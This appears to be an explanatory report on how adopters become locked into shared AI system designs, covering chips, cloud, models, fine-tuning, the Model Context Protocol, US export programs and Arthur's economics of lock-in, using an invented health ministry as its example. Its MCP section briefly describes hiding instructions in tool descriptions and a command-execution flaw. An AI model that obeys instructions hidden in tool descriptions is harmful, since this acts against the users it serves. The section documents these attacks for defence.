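# Lock-in of globally adopted AI system blueprints, and the difficulty of examining or correcting them

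## What an AI blueprint is and who depends on it

An AI blueprint is a reusable design for an AI system that many organisations copy or connect to. It covers the model, the software around the model, the protocols for exchanging data with other programs, and the rules that govern the system's behaviour. It usually also includes a reference deployment, which is an example installation that newcomers can imitate. The developer is the organisation that designs a blueprint and issues new versions of it. An adopter is a government, public body or company that runs its work on somebody else's blueprint.

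Most organisations that use advanced AI are adopters, largely because of cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft released before peer review, cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the index, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Almost every other state gets access to such models through foreign companies' networks. The index figures show where leading models originate, but not how heavily any one country depends on them. A government that uses a foreign model to edit press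 releases depends on it far less than one that uses it to run hospitals.

### What a blueprint contains

A model is only one part of an AI system, though people often say "the model" when they mean the whole system. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the outputs become useful. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model from the American company OpenAI, and ChatGPT, the company's system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications. Some of the added parts are for safety, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, so an adopter that takes only the model has to supply its own filters or do without them.

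The software layer has many makers. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, cites a count of more than 130 libraries that Caffe, an older toolkit for building AI models, depends on, and 97 modules for the better-known TensorFlow. Two adopters with different models can share dozens of these components without knowing it.

Rules of behaviour are harder to see. Some are written in instructions that accompany the model, while others come from training and are stored in its parameters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and policy choices that leave lasting traces in later versions. Its examples include reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in ways consistent with Chinese content rules. An adopter abroad that builds on such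 a model may inherit refusals that its own government did not choose.

### How adopters come to share one

The simplest route is to connect to a hosted model, which runs on the machines of its developer or a cloud company. The adopter's software sends requests over the network through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands by which one program calls on another, and receives answers but never a copy of the model. Drawing on a typology from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, Brown notes that the developer keeps a high level of control, while the customer may lack the expertise to monitor risks or correct errors in the underlying model. Expertise alone would not be enough, because the parameters stay with the developer. The arrangement still has considerable benefits for the adopter, which needs no data centre of its own and does not have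 to maintain the model.

Adopters can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Well-known families include Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Release is irreversible, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a developer cannot take back a copy that an adopter already holds. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, also asks for detailed information about the training data, which many developers of open-weight models do not publish.

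Other adopters buy a packaged stack. A stack is the set of layers an AI system needs, from chips and data centres through models to applications. In a package, one supplier or consortium delivers several of these layers together with installation and support. Governments now promote such packages abroad as national policy. Even projects with a national label often have foreign partners. In the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about seventy per cent of the national AI projects tracked have at least one, and four-fifths of those partners are American. According to the index, countries that build their own data centres to escape American cloud platforms mostly move their exposure to another layer of the same American stack.

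Many adopters will mix these routes. A ministry might rent a hosted model to draft letters but run an open-weight model in its own building for patient records, so its position would differ from one application to the next.

### Fine-tuning and derivatives

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on an adopter's own data. For example, a hospital service could fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images to improve its performance on scans. This costs a fraction of training a model from scratch, and Woodward and Rogoyski say most countries take this approach. The result is a derivative, meaning any model or product made by altering or building on another model.

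A derivative inherits much from its parent model but may lose traits the adopter wants to keep. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken the original developer's safety training. A ministry that fine-tunes a well-behaved model therefore has to test whether the new version still behaves as well.

There may be another organisation between parent and adopter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models. It found that a few groups that specialise in repackaging other developers' models, often by compressing them to fit smaller machines, accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads in the latest year of the data. An adopter that downloads one of these copies depends on both the intermediary's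 work and the developer's.

Builders can quickly change which parent model they prefer. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Qwen's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. These figures count new projects, so they show that builders chose a different starting point, but not whether anyone moved an existing application from one family to the other. The shares also depend on what is counted. Longpre and colleagues, who include image, speech and classification models, give Qwen and another Chinese family, DeepSeek, only 14 per cent of recent downloads between them. Still, the size of the swing suggests that sharing a design doesn't always trap the people who share it.

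### Unable to leave, unable to examine, unable to correct

Lock-in occurs when an adopter stays with a design because the switching cost outweighs the benefit, even if a better design exists. The switching cost is everything the adopter must spend or lose to change: new software, repeated fine-tuning, new tests, staff training, and perhaps a period of running two systems side by side. Jedlička links lock-in to path dependence, in which past decisions narrow present options, and observes that lock-in often results less from technical merit than from coordination, sunk costs, routine and small accidents.

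People who complain about lock-in often also complain that adopters cannot examine or repair the systems they use. These three problems have different causes. Whether adopters can leave a system depends mostly on the cost of switching, while examining it takes permission, information and skill. Whether they can correct it depends on who controls the version in use. Any of these problems can occur without the other two, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

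Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows how users can be unable to leave a standard. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict between railways that had built to different widths, and in the United States a single gauge displaced more than twenty incompatible ones after the Civil War. Anyone can measure a gauge, and a railway company can repair its own track and engines without asking permission. But a company that wanted a wider gauge would have to rebuild its lines and give up through traffic with its neighbours. The American case also shows that lock-in can be overcome, since the older gauges had their own installed base of track and rolling stock.

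An adopter may be able to change or replace a model but not fully examine it, as when the developer of an open-weight model keeps its training data secret. The adopter can inspect the model's parameters, retrain it to change its behaviour, or replace it with another family, as many builders of new derivatives evidently did, but it cannot find out what the model learned from. If the model scores well on a medical examination, for instance, the adopter cannot be sure whether the questions and answers were already in the training data. This situation has become more common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025. Examination is even more restricted for ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system that American police forces use. Brown cites an Associated Press review which found that the company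 guards the system's workings as a trade secret, to the point that defence lawyers could not probe them in court. The police presumably rely on the company for repairs too, so the system is difficult both to examine and to correct.

Italy's dispute with OpenAI in 2023 is close to a pure case of being unable to correct an AI system. The Italian data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT from processing Italian users' personal data. It listed the changes it wanted, including privacy information, a clear legal basis for using personal data, tools for people to exercise their rights, and better protection for children. Italy could also do without the service for a time. But the authority could not make the changes itself, so it used the block to press OpenAI to make them. The authority is an imperfect parallel for an adopter because it was a regulator, and the faults it named were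 more in the service's terms and safeguards than in a model's parameters. Still, a customer that finds a recurring error in a hosted model is in much the same position, usually with less leverage.

Open weights change this last condition in two ways. An adopter that holds the parameters can attempt its own repair, but the developer can no longer repair everyone's copy at once. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a host can roll out a fix to all users of a hosted model, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to install it.

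An audit is a formal, structured and independent examination of a particular system that produces documented findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, adds that the auditor must be qualified and must work from evidence, such as an organisation's records and technologies as well as its claims. Ordinary use does not count as an audit, even over a long period, and neither does a developer's test of its own product. Which part of the blueprint the auditor examines also matters. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) discusses a scheme by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues with three layers: the developer's governance, the model, and the application in its real setting. An adopter can usually arrange an audit of its own applications, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, such an audit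 is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

### An example adopter

Suppose the health ministry of a mid-sized country runs 40 applications on one blueprint. One might sort referral letters, another might answer patients' questions and a third might summarise case notes. The ministry has three fine-tuned models, 12,000 staff use the applications, and the annual bill is 10 million in the national currency. The ministry and all these figures are invented.

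The annual bill averages about 833 for each member of staff, or 250,000 for each application. These averages don't reflect important differences between applications. One that drafts appointment letters may be easy to move and harmless when it errs, whereas one that ranks patients by urgency is hard to move and its errors can cause harm. The bill is also a poor guide to the switching cost because it leaves out the ministry's own investment in software, testing and training. The ministry's position on each of the three conditions may vary between applications too. For example, it could have full access to one of its fine-tuned models and none to the hosted model behind the other applications.

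### Two starting views

Supporters of common designs argue that the ministry could not pay for a leading model of its own, and that a homemade substitute would probably be worse. A shared blueprint gives it compatible software, a pool of suppliers, staff who already know the system, and a cost split among many customers. It also lets the ministry benefit from other users' repairs. Brown describes how companies with the necessary expertise fix faults in open-source components and can contribute the fixes back to everyone who uses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* extends the argument to scrutiny, saying that improvements to a leading model benefit the many applications built on it, and that a credible shared audit would spare each agency from evaluating the model itself. Much of this is still a proposal, but the paper cites pre-release tests by British and American government institutes that found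 safety problems, which developers then fixed.

Supporters of this view can accept that dependence exists. *Sovereign AI* (2025) holds that some dependencies are inevitable and acceptable, and compares AI with electricity and the internet. It represents a country's openness to foreign models, clouds and research on a scale from 0 (complete self-sufficiency) to 1 (a highly networked position), and planners choose a point on that scale. A common design also does not always need a single point of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models distribute power, reduce single points of failure and are easier for safety researchers to study.

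People who fear common designs worry that a flaw, like a repair, can reach thousands of adopters. Brown cites researchers who showed that a weakness in numpy, a widely used library for numerical work, could crash TensorFlow applications that relied on it. The same concern applies to models. Researchers use the term "monoculture" for the general condition in which many decision-makers use one system or share a component.

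*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* also raises a concern about power, arguing that selling models as a service creates global technical and commercial dependence and discourages others from developing their own. Events in June 2026 illustrated this dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United States required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Adopters were forced to stop using the models, which is roughly the opposite of lock-in, but both situations result from adopters' lack of control.

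Poorer countries have the least room to bargain. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) observes that foreign companies develop, host and update the great majority of the consumer AI systems documented in Latin America and the Caribbean. It suggests that philanthropy may be adding to this dependence, citing a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation for health, education and economic mobility programmes in low- and middle-income countries. But it says such a partnership could become useful infrastructure if it paid for independent evaluation of the systems it funds, and for open testing tools that work with any model and outlast any single provider.

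## Tracing what an adopter commits to, layer by layer

An adopter rarely commits to a blueprint in a single decision. It commits to different things at different layers of the stack, usually to several organisations, and its suppliers make some of the choices. The health ministry in the example pays one annual bill, but it relies on chips whose maker it may never deal with, a data centre, several models, and the working habits that 12,000 people have built around them.

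### Chips and their programming toolkits

AI models run on chips that carry out many multiplications at the same time. Bresnick (2026), in the Fortune commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, reports that four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design nearly all the AI chips deployed in data centres. Manufacturing is also concentrated, and Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, singles out the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company for its outsize importance.

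Software is most of what ties an adopter to one designer's chips. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a toolkit that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. Programmers write code in an extended form of an ordinary programming language, and Nvidia's compiler turns it into commands for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also supplies libraries of finely tuned routines for the operations that AI models repeat most often. Most AI developers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls these libraries for them, so they never write CUDA code themselves.

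The strength of the tie depends on how much code is specific to Nvidia's chips. A model that uses only PyTorch's standard operations can often run on AMD's chips, because AMD's own toolkit, ROCm, works with PyTorch. Routines written directly in CUDA for speed must be translated and retested for AMD's chips, where they may run more slowly at first. CUDA also has advantages for its users. It is free to download, programs for older Nvidia chips usually run on newer ones, and many engineers already know it.

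An adopter that rents a hosted model has no CUDA code of its own to maintain. The host deals with the chip company and could change chips without the adopter noticing, so at this layer the adopter is mostly exposed to price and supply.

The supply of advanced chips depends partly on the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent if certain reporting requirements are met. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the United Arab Emirates now needs licences too, except for dealings among preapproved organisations. A Brazilian ministry that wants advanced chips for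 its own data centre therefore needs a licence, while an American cloud company building in the same city may not. Renting from the American company is presumably easier as a result.

### Cloud and data centres

Besides renting machines, a cloud customer stores its records in the provider's databases, sets up user accounts and permissions in the provider's system, and configures its security and monitoring tools. Each provider has its own versions of these services, so the customer must change any application that uses them before moving it to another provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the cloud market, according to Bresnick.

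A government that wants a data centre in its own country takes on longer commitments. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a billion-dollar data centre in Kenya. The project stalled when the government balked at the long-term financial guarantees and energy infrastructure it would have had to provide.

Ownership at this layer can also be split. Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, is installing Nvidia chips in five African countries, starting with 3,000 at a site in South Africa. Cassava already owned data centres, a renewable-energy business and a fibre network running from Cape Town to Cairo. An adopter that rents from Cassava is renting from an African company that relies on Nvidia for its chips.

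The Atlantic Council concludes from these and similar cases that the lower layers are harder to replace than models, and that dependency persists because switching costs come mainly from infrastructure. Its cases support part of this. They show that finance, power and permits decide which stack a country gets, but none follows an adopter that tried to leave a stack already in use.

### Models, and who hosts them

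With a hosted model, the adopter commits to the developer's request format, prices, terms of use and timetable for retiring old versions. The request format is usually the least restrictive of these commitments, because many providers accept the format OpenAI established. The developer controls the rest, within limits that its government can change, as the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models showed.

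Adopters of an open-weight model can choose the model and its host separately. Bresnick reports that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon's Bedrock service, offer DeepSeek's latest model. A customer dissatisfied with one host can use the same model through another, or run it on their own machines.

The adopter still commits to the developer's licence, and licences differ. According to Bresnick, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI requires companies to negotiate with it if they serve its Kimi K3 model and have annual sales above $20 million. A health ministry that runs such a model for its own staff may never be subject to such a condition, but the company that hosts the model for the ministry might be.

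### Fine-tuned derivatives

A derivative is more closely tied to its parent than its owner may expect, as a common fine-tuning method called low-rank adaptation shows. The method, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021, leaves the parent's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a parent table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, it might train two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Multiplied together, they give a table the same size as the original, and the software adds the two. The thin tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 per cent of the original, which keeps the cost of fine-tuning low.

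But the adapter is a set of corrections to one particular parent. They would be meaningless if added to another family's parameters, and often the tables would be the wrong size. An adopter that changes parent has to train a new adapter.

An adopter can reuse its training data with another model, so the most useful thing to keep is the original examples, in a format any model can use. This matters most when the adopter fine-tunes on a developer's hosted service, because the developer keeps the new parameters and the fine-tuned model usually becomes unavailable when the developer retires the model it was built on.

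### Prompts and tests

Most applications send the model a standing set of instructions, called a prompt, with each user's request. Prompts are plain text and the adopter normally owns them, but over months of use, staff adjust the wording to suit one model's behaviour. An instruction that stops one model from giving long-winded answers could make another omit a patient's allergies.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how this layer is growing in software development. Engineering guidelines and specifications that people used to write for colleagues increasingly serve as directives for AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out a task in several steps. The agents use test results to choose their next step. If the same thing happens in a ministry, its ordinary policy documents will gradually become part of its AI system, and someone will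 need to know which applications depend on them.

Unlike prompts, tests can describe the job without reference to any model. A set of 500 past referral letters, each labeled with the department that should have received it, works equally well for judging the current model and a proposed replacement.

### The Model Context Protocol

An AI application becomes more useful when the model can look up a record, search a document store or book an appointment. Until recently, developers usually built each connection to an outside tool or data source separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common set of rules for these connections.

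An MCP connection has two main parts, a server and a client. The server is a program that provides access to a tool or database and lists the available functions, with a description of each and the information it needs. The client, which is inside the AI application, passes this list to the model. When the model selects a function, the client sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

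If the ministry's 40 applications all needed access to the same ten record systems, separate connections could require 400 pieces of software (40 × 10). With a shared protocol such as MCP, the ministry needs one client in each application and one server for each record system, or 50 pieces in all. The servers should also work with a rival developer's model. MCP therefore makes it easier to change models, but it also commits the adopter to MCP itself.

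Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. Microsoft also built it into its products. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body co-founded by Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. It sits within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many shared software projects. No single developer now owns the protocol, but an adopter still depends on a fairly small group of maintainers who decide what goes into each revision.

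The protocol's first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was calling it and what they were allowed to do. A revision in March 2025 added one, based on OAuth, a widely used system for granting limited access to online accounts. In June 2025 the maintainers tightened the rules to make it harder for a malicious server to misuse permission meant for another server. Authorisation remained optional, so an adopter cannot assume that every server following the protocol has it.

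In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs warned that a malicious MCP server could hide instructions in a tool's description, where the model would read them but a user probably wouldn't. The protocol's documentation tells developers to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and leaves enforcement to application developers. A year later another company, OX Security, reported that the way MCP's official software kits start programs on a local machine could let an attacker run commands there. Anthropic declined to change the design, calling the behaviour expected and saying that developers were responsible for checking what their applications pass on.

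This reply is defensible, because a protocol designed to start programs and call tools has no way to identify which ones an adopter wants. But it leaves thousands of developers to take the same precaution separately, and some will omit it. An adopter that buys a ready-made MCP server therefore needs to ask who checked it.

### Staff habits

People who use a system daily learn which requests work, which answers need checking and which tasks not to give it. No supplier owns this knowledge, and much of it would still be useful with a different model. A clerk who has learned to check dates in one model's summaries will probably check them in another's. Other habits are riskier to carry over. A nurse who has found that the present model never confuses two particular drugs may stop looking for that error, even though the next model might make it.

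### The American AI Exports Program

The United States promotes packages of these layers abroad through the American AI Exports Program. The program's rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a Federal Register notice. The notice carries out an executive order meant to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from American adversaries. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), a senior official expresses hope that the next generation of global AI infrastructure will be "built on American technology, standards, and values".

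Companies apply in groups called consortia. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two types. Pre-set consortia keep a complete package ready for any suitable buyer, while on-demand consortia form around one deal and supply only the layers it needs.

A pre-set package must cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks
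2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare data for use by AI
3. AI models and systems
4. Security for those models and systems
5. Applications for particular sectors or tasks, such as healthcare or government administration

The consortium has to offer all five layers, but the notice expressly allows a transaction to use only some of them. A health ministry could in principle buy the security layer and an application, and keep its existing data centre.

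For hardware, the Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's total value is American. If the hardware was worth $100 million and only $40 million of that was American content, the consortium would lose the presumption, but the department could still approve the package. The calculation is based on the value of manufacturing in the United States, so a chip that an American company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes may not fully count as American.

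For models, the owner of the intellectual property must be at least 51 per cent owned and controlled by Americans, and must be free of ownership or control by a "country of concern". Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that this term currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Open-weight models are exempt from the 51 per cent requirement if a qualifying American company handles their deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. A French open-weight model could therefore enter a package through an American company, but Qwen or DeepSeek could not, because the exemption does not lift the ban on ownership or control by a country of concern.

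The notice also bars Chinese companies from being members, subcontractors or local partners of a consortium. For hardware, it asks applicants to disclose any products from such companies, which suggests that some Chinese parts may still be acceptable. Another exception allows a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" to supply the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. This gives a government some room to source one layer from a capable domestic company.

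Successful applicants receive a "designation", which puts their package on a menu that American officials present to foreign buyers. They may also get priority in export-licence reviews, introductions to foreign governments and referrals to federal lenders. The notice does not guarantee any of this support or that a licence will be granted.

A designated package is attractive to a ministry with few engineers because its suppliers have already agreed to work together and have had to describe their privacy and security measures to the government. But while a proposal must identify who will build, own, operate and support the package, it does not have to include a plan for the buyer's departure or a right for the buyer to inspect the model. The Atlantic Council observes that the criteria also do not measure how good the models are. A buyer would have to settle all these matters in its own contract.

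### Designations so far

Axios, in *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026), described the program's rollout in March as delayed and sometimes confused. Applications closed on 30 June, and the International Trade Administration reported 78 of them in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

The Commerce Department designated the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Some companies lead several consortia, and *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026) counts 19 lead companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages. Salesforce, an American business software company, offers its own cloud system on American infrastructure,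 data management from Informatica, and Agentforce, a platform for running AI agents. The agents can use Salesforce's models or other companies'. A buyer could perhaps change the model fairly easily, but agents built on Agentforce would be harder to move to another platform.

A designation gives a consortium access to government support. The Free Press Journal points out that it does not give the consortium an export contract. At the start of December 2026, no sale of a designated package had been confirmed. On-demand applications opened on 30 November, so the first sales may come through that route and include fewer than five layers.

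As announced, a large chip deal with Qatar covers only part of one layer, though it is easy to mistake for such a sale. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in the country. The announcement deals with the chips and the security conditions attached to them, and does not mention the exports program.

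### The Digital Silk Road and Chinese open-weight models

China began earlier with its Digital Silk Road, which combines state-backed finance with exports of Chinese technology to governments in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. According to the Atlantic Council, Huawei's cloud business has marketed combined cloud and AI packages in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and North Africa, and has a large presence in Thailand. Much of Africa already uses Chinese network equipment and inexpensive Chinese phones, so a Chinese AI service can be a small addition to what people have. The Atlantic Council compares this with Huawei's earlier rise in African telecommunications, which it attributes to finance, bundled infrastructure and fast installation more than to superior technology.

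Chinese models also spread without any government package, because anyone can download them. The Atlantic Council reports that by late 2025 Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and that Chinese models accounted for more than 45 per cent of downloads among leading open models. The Chinese share is much lower in Longpre and colleagues' broader count, and higher in Lambert and Brand's count of new derivatives.

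None of these figures measures how many organisations rely on a Chinese model. One company may download the same model hundreds of times as it sets up new machines, while a customer who uses DeepSeek through Amazon downloads nothing.

The Atlantic Council argues that American and Chinese models are both good enough for many public-sector uses in emerging markets, so cost and infrastructure matter more than quality. It adds that if the best models pull far ahead again, for instance in work by AI agents, access to them could matter more than avoiding dependence on one stack.

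### Stacks with layers from several countries

Bresnick's commentary shows that an adopter's stack can combine American and Chinese layers, so dividing adopters into those with an American stack and those with a Chinese one can be misleading. American-owned data centres full of American chips rent capacity to companies that serve Chinese models to customers around the world, and Nvidia publishes resources to help companies run several Chinese models on its chips. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad, so its models often reach foreign users on American equipment.

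The commentary treats this as a problem for Washington, because each new American data centre can help Chinese models spread. The November chip rule does not remove the problem, because it restricts chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and the customers here are mostly companies outside China running models they already have.

The mixture may be an advantage for the adopter. Suppose a ministry runs a Qwen model on Nvidia chips that it owns. The United States could refuse it more chips, and Alibaba could stop releasing new versions, but neither could easily switch off the system already in place. If the ministry rented the same model from an American cloud company, it would lose part of that protection, because the company could withdraw the service. An adopter therefore needs to know who can interrupt each layer as well as where it comes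 from.

### An inventory for the example ministry

The invented health ministry can now list its commitments. Suppose 28 of its 40 applications use a hosted model without modification. Another eight use two derivatives that the ministry fine-tuned on the developer's hosted service, and the last four use a derivative of an open-weight model that runs on the ministry's own machines. All 40 reach the ministry's ten record systems through MCP.

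| Layer | What the ministry has committed to | Who controls it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and toolkit | Nvidia chips and CUDA on its own machines; whatever chips the host uses elsewhere | Nvidia and the host, subject to American export licences | AMD chips with ROCm on its own machines |
| Cloud and data centre | Storage, user accounts and security settings for 36 applications | An American cloud company | Another cloud company, or a national data centre |
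| Hosted model | 28 applications | The developer | A rival hosted model, or an open-weight model |
| Two derivatives on the hosted service | 8 applications | The developer holds the parameters; the ministry holds the training data | New derivatives of an open-weight model, trained on the same data |
| Derivative of an open-weight model | 4 applications | The ministry; the original developer decides on new versions of the parent | A derivative of another open-weight family |
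| Prompts and tests | Instructions and test cases for 40 applications | The ministry | New prompts, checked with the existing tests |
| Tool connections | MCP servers for ten record systems | The ministry runs the servers; the protocol's maintainers set the rules | Separate connections to each system |
| Staff habits | The working routines of 12,000 people | The ministry and its staff | Retraining |

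Some of these substitutes would change less than they appear to. A rival hosted model might run in the same cloud company's data centres and on the same Nvidia chips, so the ministry would have a new developer but still depend on the same cloud company and chipmaker. Before counting a product as a substitute, the ministry should ask the supplier where it runs and which other companies it depends on. The ministry should also check that it holds the training data, prompts and tests that the table places under its control. If a contractor built the applications, the only complete copies may be in the contractor's account.

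## Estimating how hard it has become to switch

The health ministry's inventory lists what it would have to replace, but not how hard the replacement would be. That depends partly on how much the ministry gains from using the same design as other organisations, and partly on the cost of the move itself. Economists have studied both since the 1980s, using typewriters, video recorders and railways as their main examples. They broadly agree that early choices can have lasting effects, but disagree about how often those choices leave people stuck with a bad design.

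### Arthur's model of competing designs

The economist W. Brian Arthur devised a simple model of how one design drives out another. He set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and later published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each chooses design A or design B and keeps it permanently. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but an adopter also gains more from choosing a design the more earlier adopters it has, because designs tend to improve with use.

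Take an adopter who values B at 10 and A at 8 before counting anyone else, and who gains 0.1 for each earlier adopter. The payoffs are:

- Design A: 8 + 0.1 × (number of earlier adopters of A)
- Design B: 10 + 0.1 × (number of earlier adopters of B)

This adopter chooses A once A's lead exceeds (10 − 8) ÷ 0.1, or 20. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a paper on computer models, gives the general rule that the lead must exceed the difference in natural value divided by the gain per earlier adopter.

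Suppose A has 50 adopters and B has 30. Both designs are worth 13 to this adopter. One more adopter for A raises its value to 13.1, and from then on even people who prefer B choose A. Each of these choices adds to A's lead, so B gets no new adopters.

Adopters who prefer A have a matching threshold. If they value A at 10 and B at 8, they choose B once it leads by more than 20. Until one design gets that far ahead, everyone follows their own preference and the lead moves up or down by one at random, like a running score of heads against tails. Arthur shows that the lead is certain to cross one of the thresholds eventually. With these numbers it takes 441 adopters on average (21 × 21), assuming that an adopter who faces a tie follows their own preference. Nobody can predict the winner at the start, but an early lead of seven adopters raises A's chance of winning from a half to two-thirds.

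The winner may also be the worse design in the long run. Suppose now that all adopters are alike, and that A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each of its earlier adopters, while B is worth 8 plus 0.3 for each of its own. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20 to the next one. If all 100 had chosen B, B would be worth 38.

The cost of correcting this outcome grows with time. At the start, subsidies totalling just over 7.7, spread across the first seven adopters, would have put B ahead. After 100 people have chosen A, the subsidies would have to total about 246, spread across some 40 adopters. A small subsidy at that stage achieves nothing, so Arthur doubts that ordinary taxes and subsidies can dislodge an established design.

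The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Sellers do not set prices in it, so the developer of B cannot offer early customers a discount, as a company that expected to recover the money probably would. The gain from earlier adopters also never levels off. Arthur notes that if it does, both designs can survive, and that differences in adopters' needs can have the same effect. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine until the 1920s because the more efficient one worked only with a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers differed in their access to those grades.

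The model's most important omission for the ministry is that nobody ever switches. It describes only how newcomers choose, so a lead of 21 shows that a market has tipped, but not that existing users would find it expensive to leave. An adopter may be able to leave the most popular design cheaply, or be unable to afford to leave an old one that newcomers avoid.

### Network effects between AI adopters

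The gain from earlier adopters is a network effect. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, cites the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro for the idea and illustrates it with railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Katz and Shapiro also pointed out that the effect can be indirect. A telephone becomes more useful directly, because there are more people to call, while the owner of a video recorder benefits from other owners because shops stock more tapes in a popular format.

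AI models resemble video recorders more than telephones, because users benefit mainly indirectly when others adopt the same one. If a second ministry adopts the same model as the first, the first may gain a larger supply of engineers, ready-made tools and published fixes, but its model won't sort referral letters any better.

Some of these gains don't require organisations to share a model. In Katz and Shapiro's analysis, users of compatible products belong to one larger network, and a shared protocol such as MCP has a similar effect in AI. This shifts some of the network effect from individual models to the protocol, which may become harder to replace than the models that use it.

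Arthur adds in his 1989 article that lock-in can become more likely when adopters correctly anticipate what later adopters will choose. A ministry that wants a system for ten years will favour a design it expects others to support for that long. If enough ministries expect the same, their purchases help make it true, whatever the design's merits.

### The dispute over QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, gave what became the standard example of a market settling on an inferior design, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters on his early typewriter by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

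QWERTY's early lead was slight. The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars did not jam, so their makers could use other layouts. One such layout, the Ideal keyboard, had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

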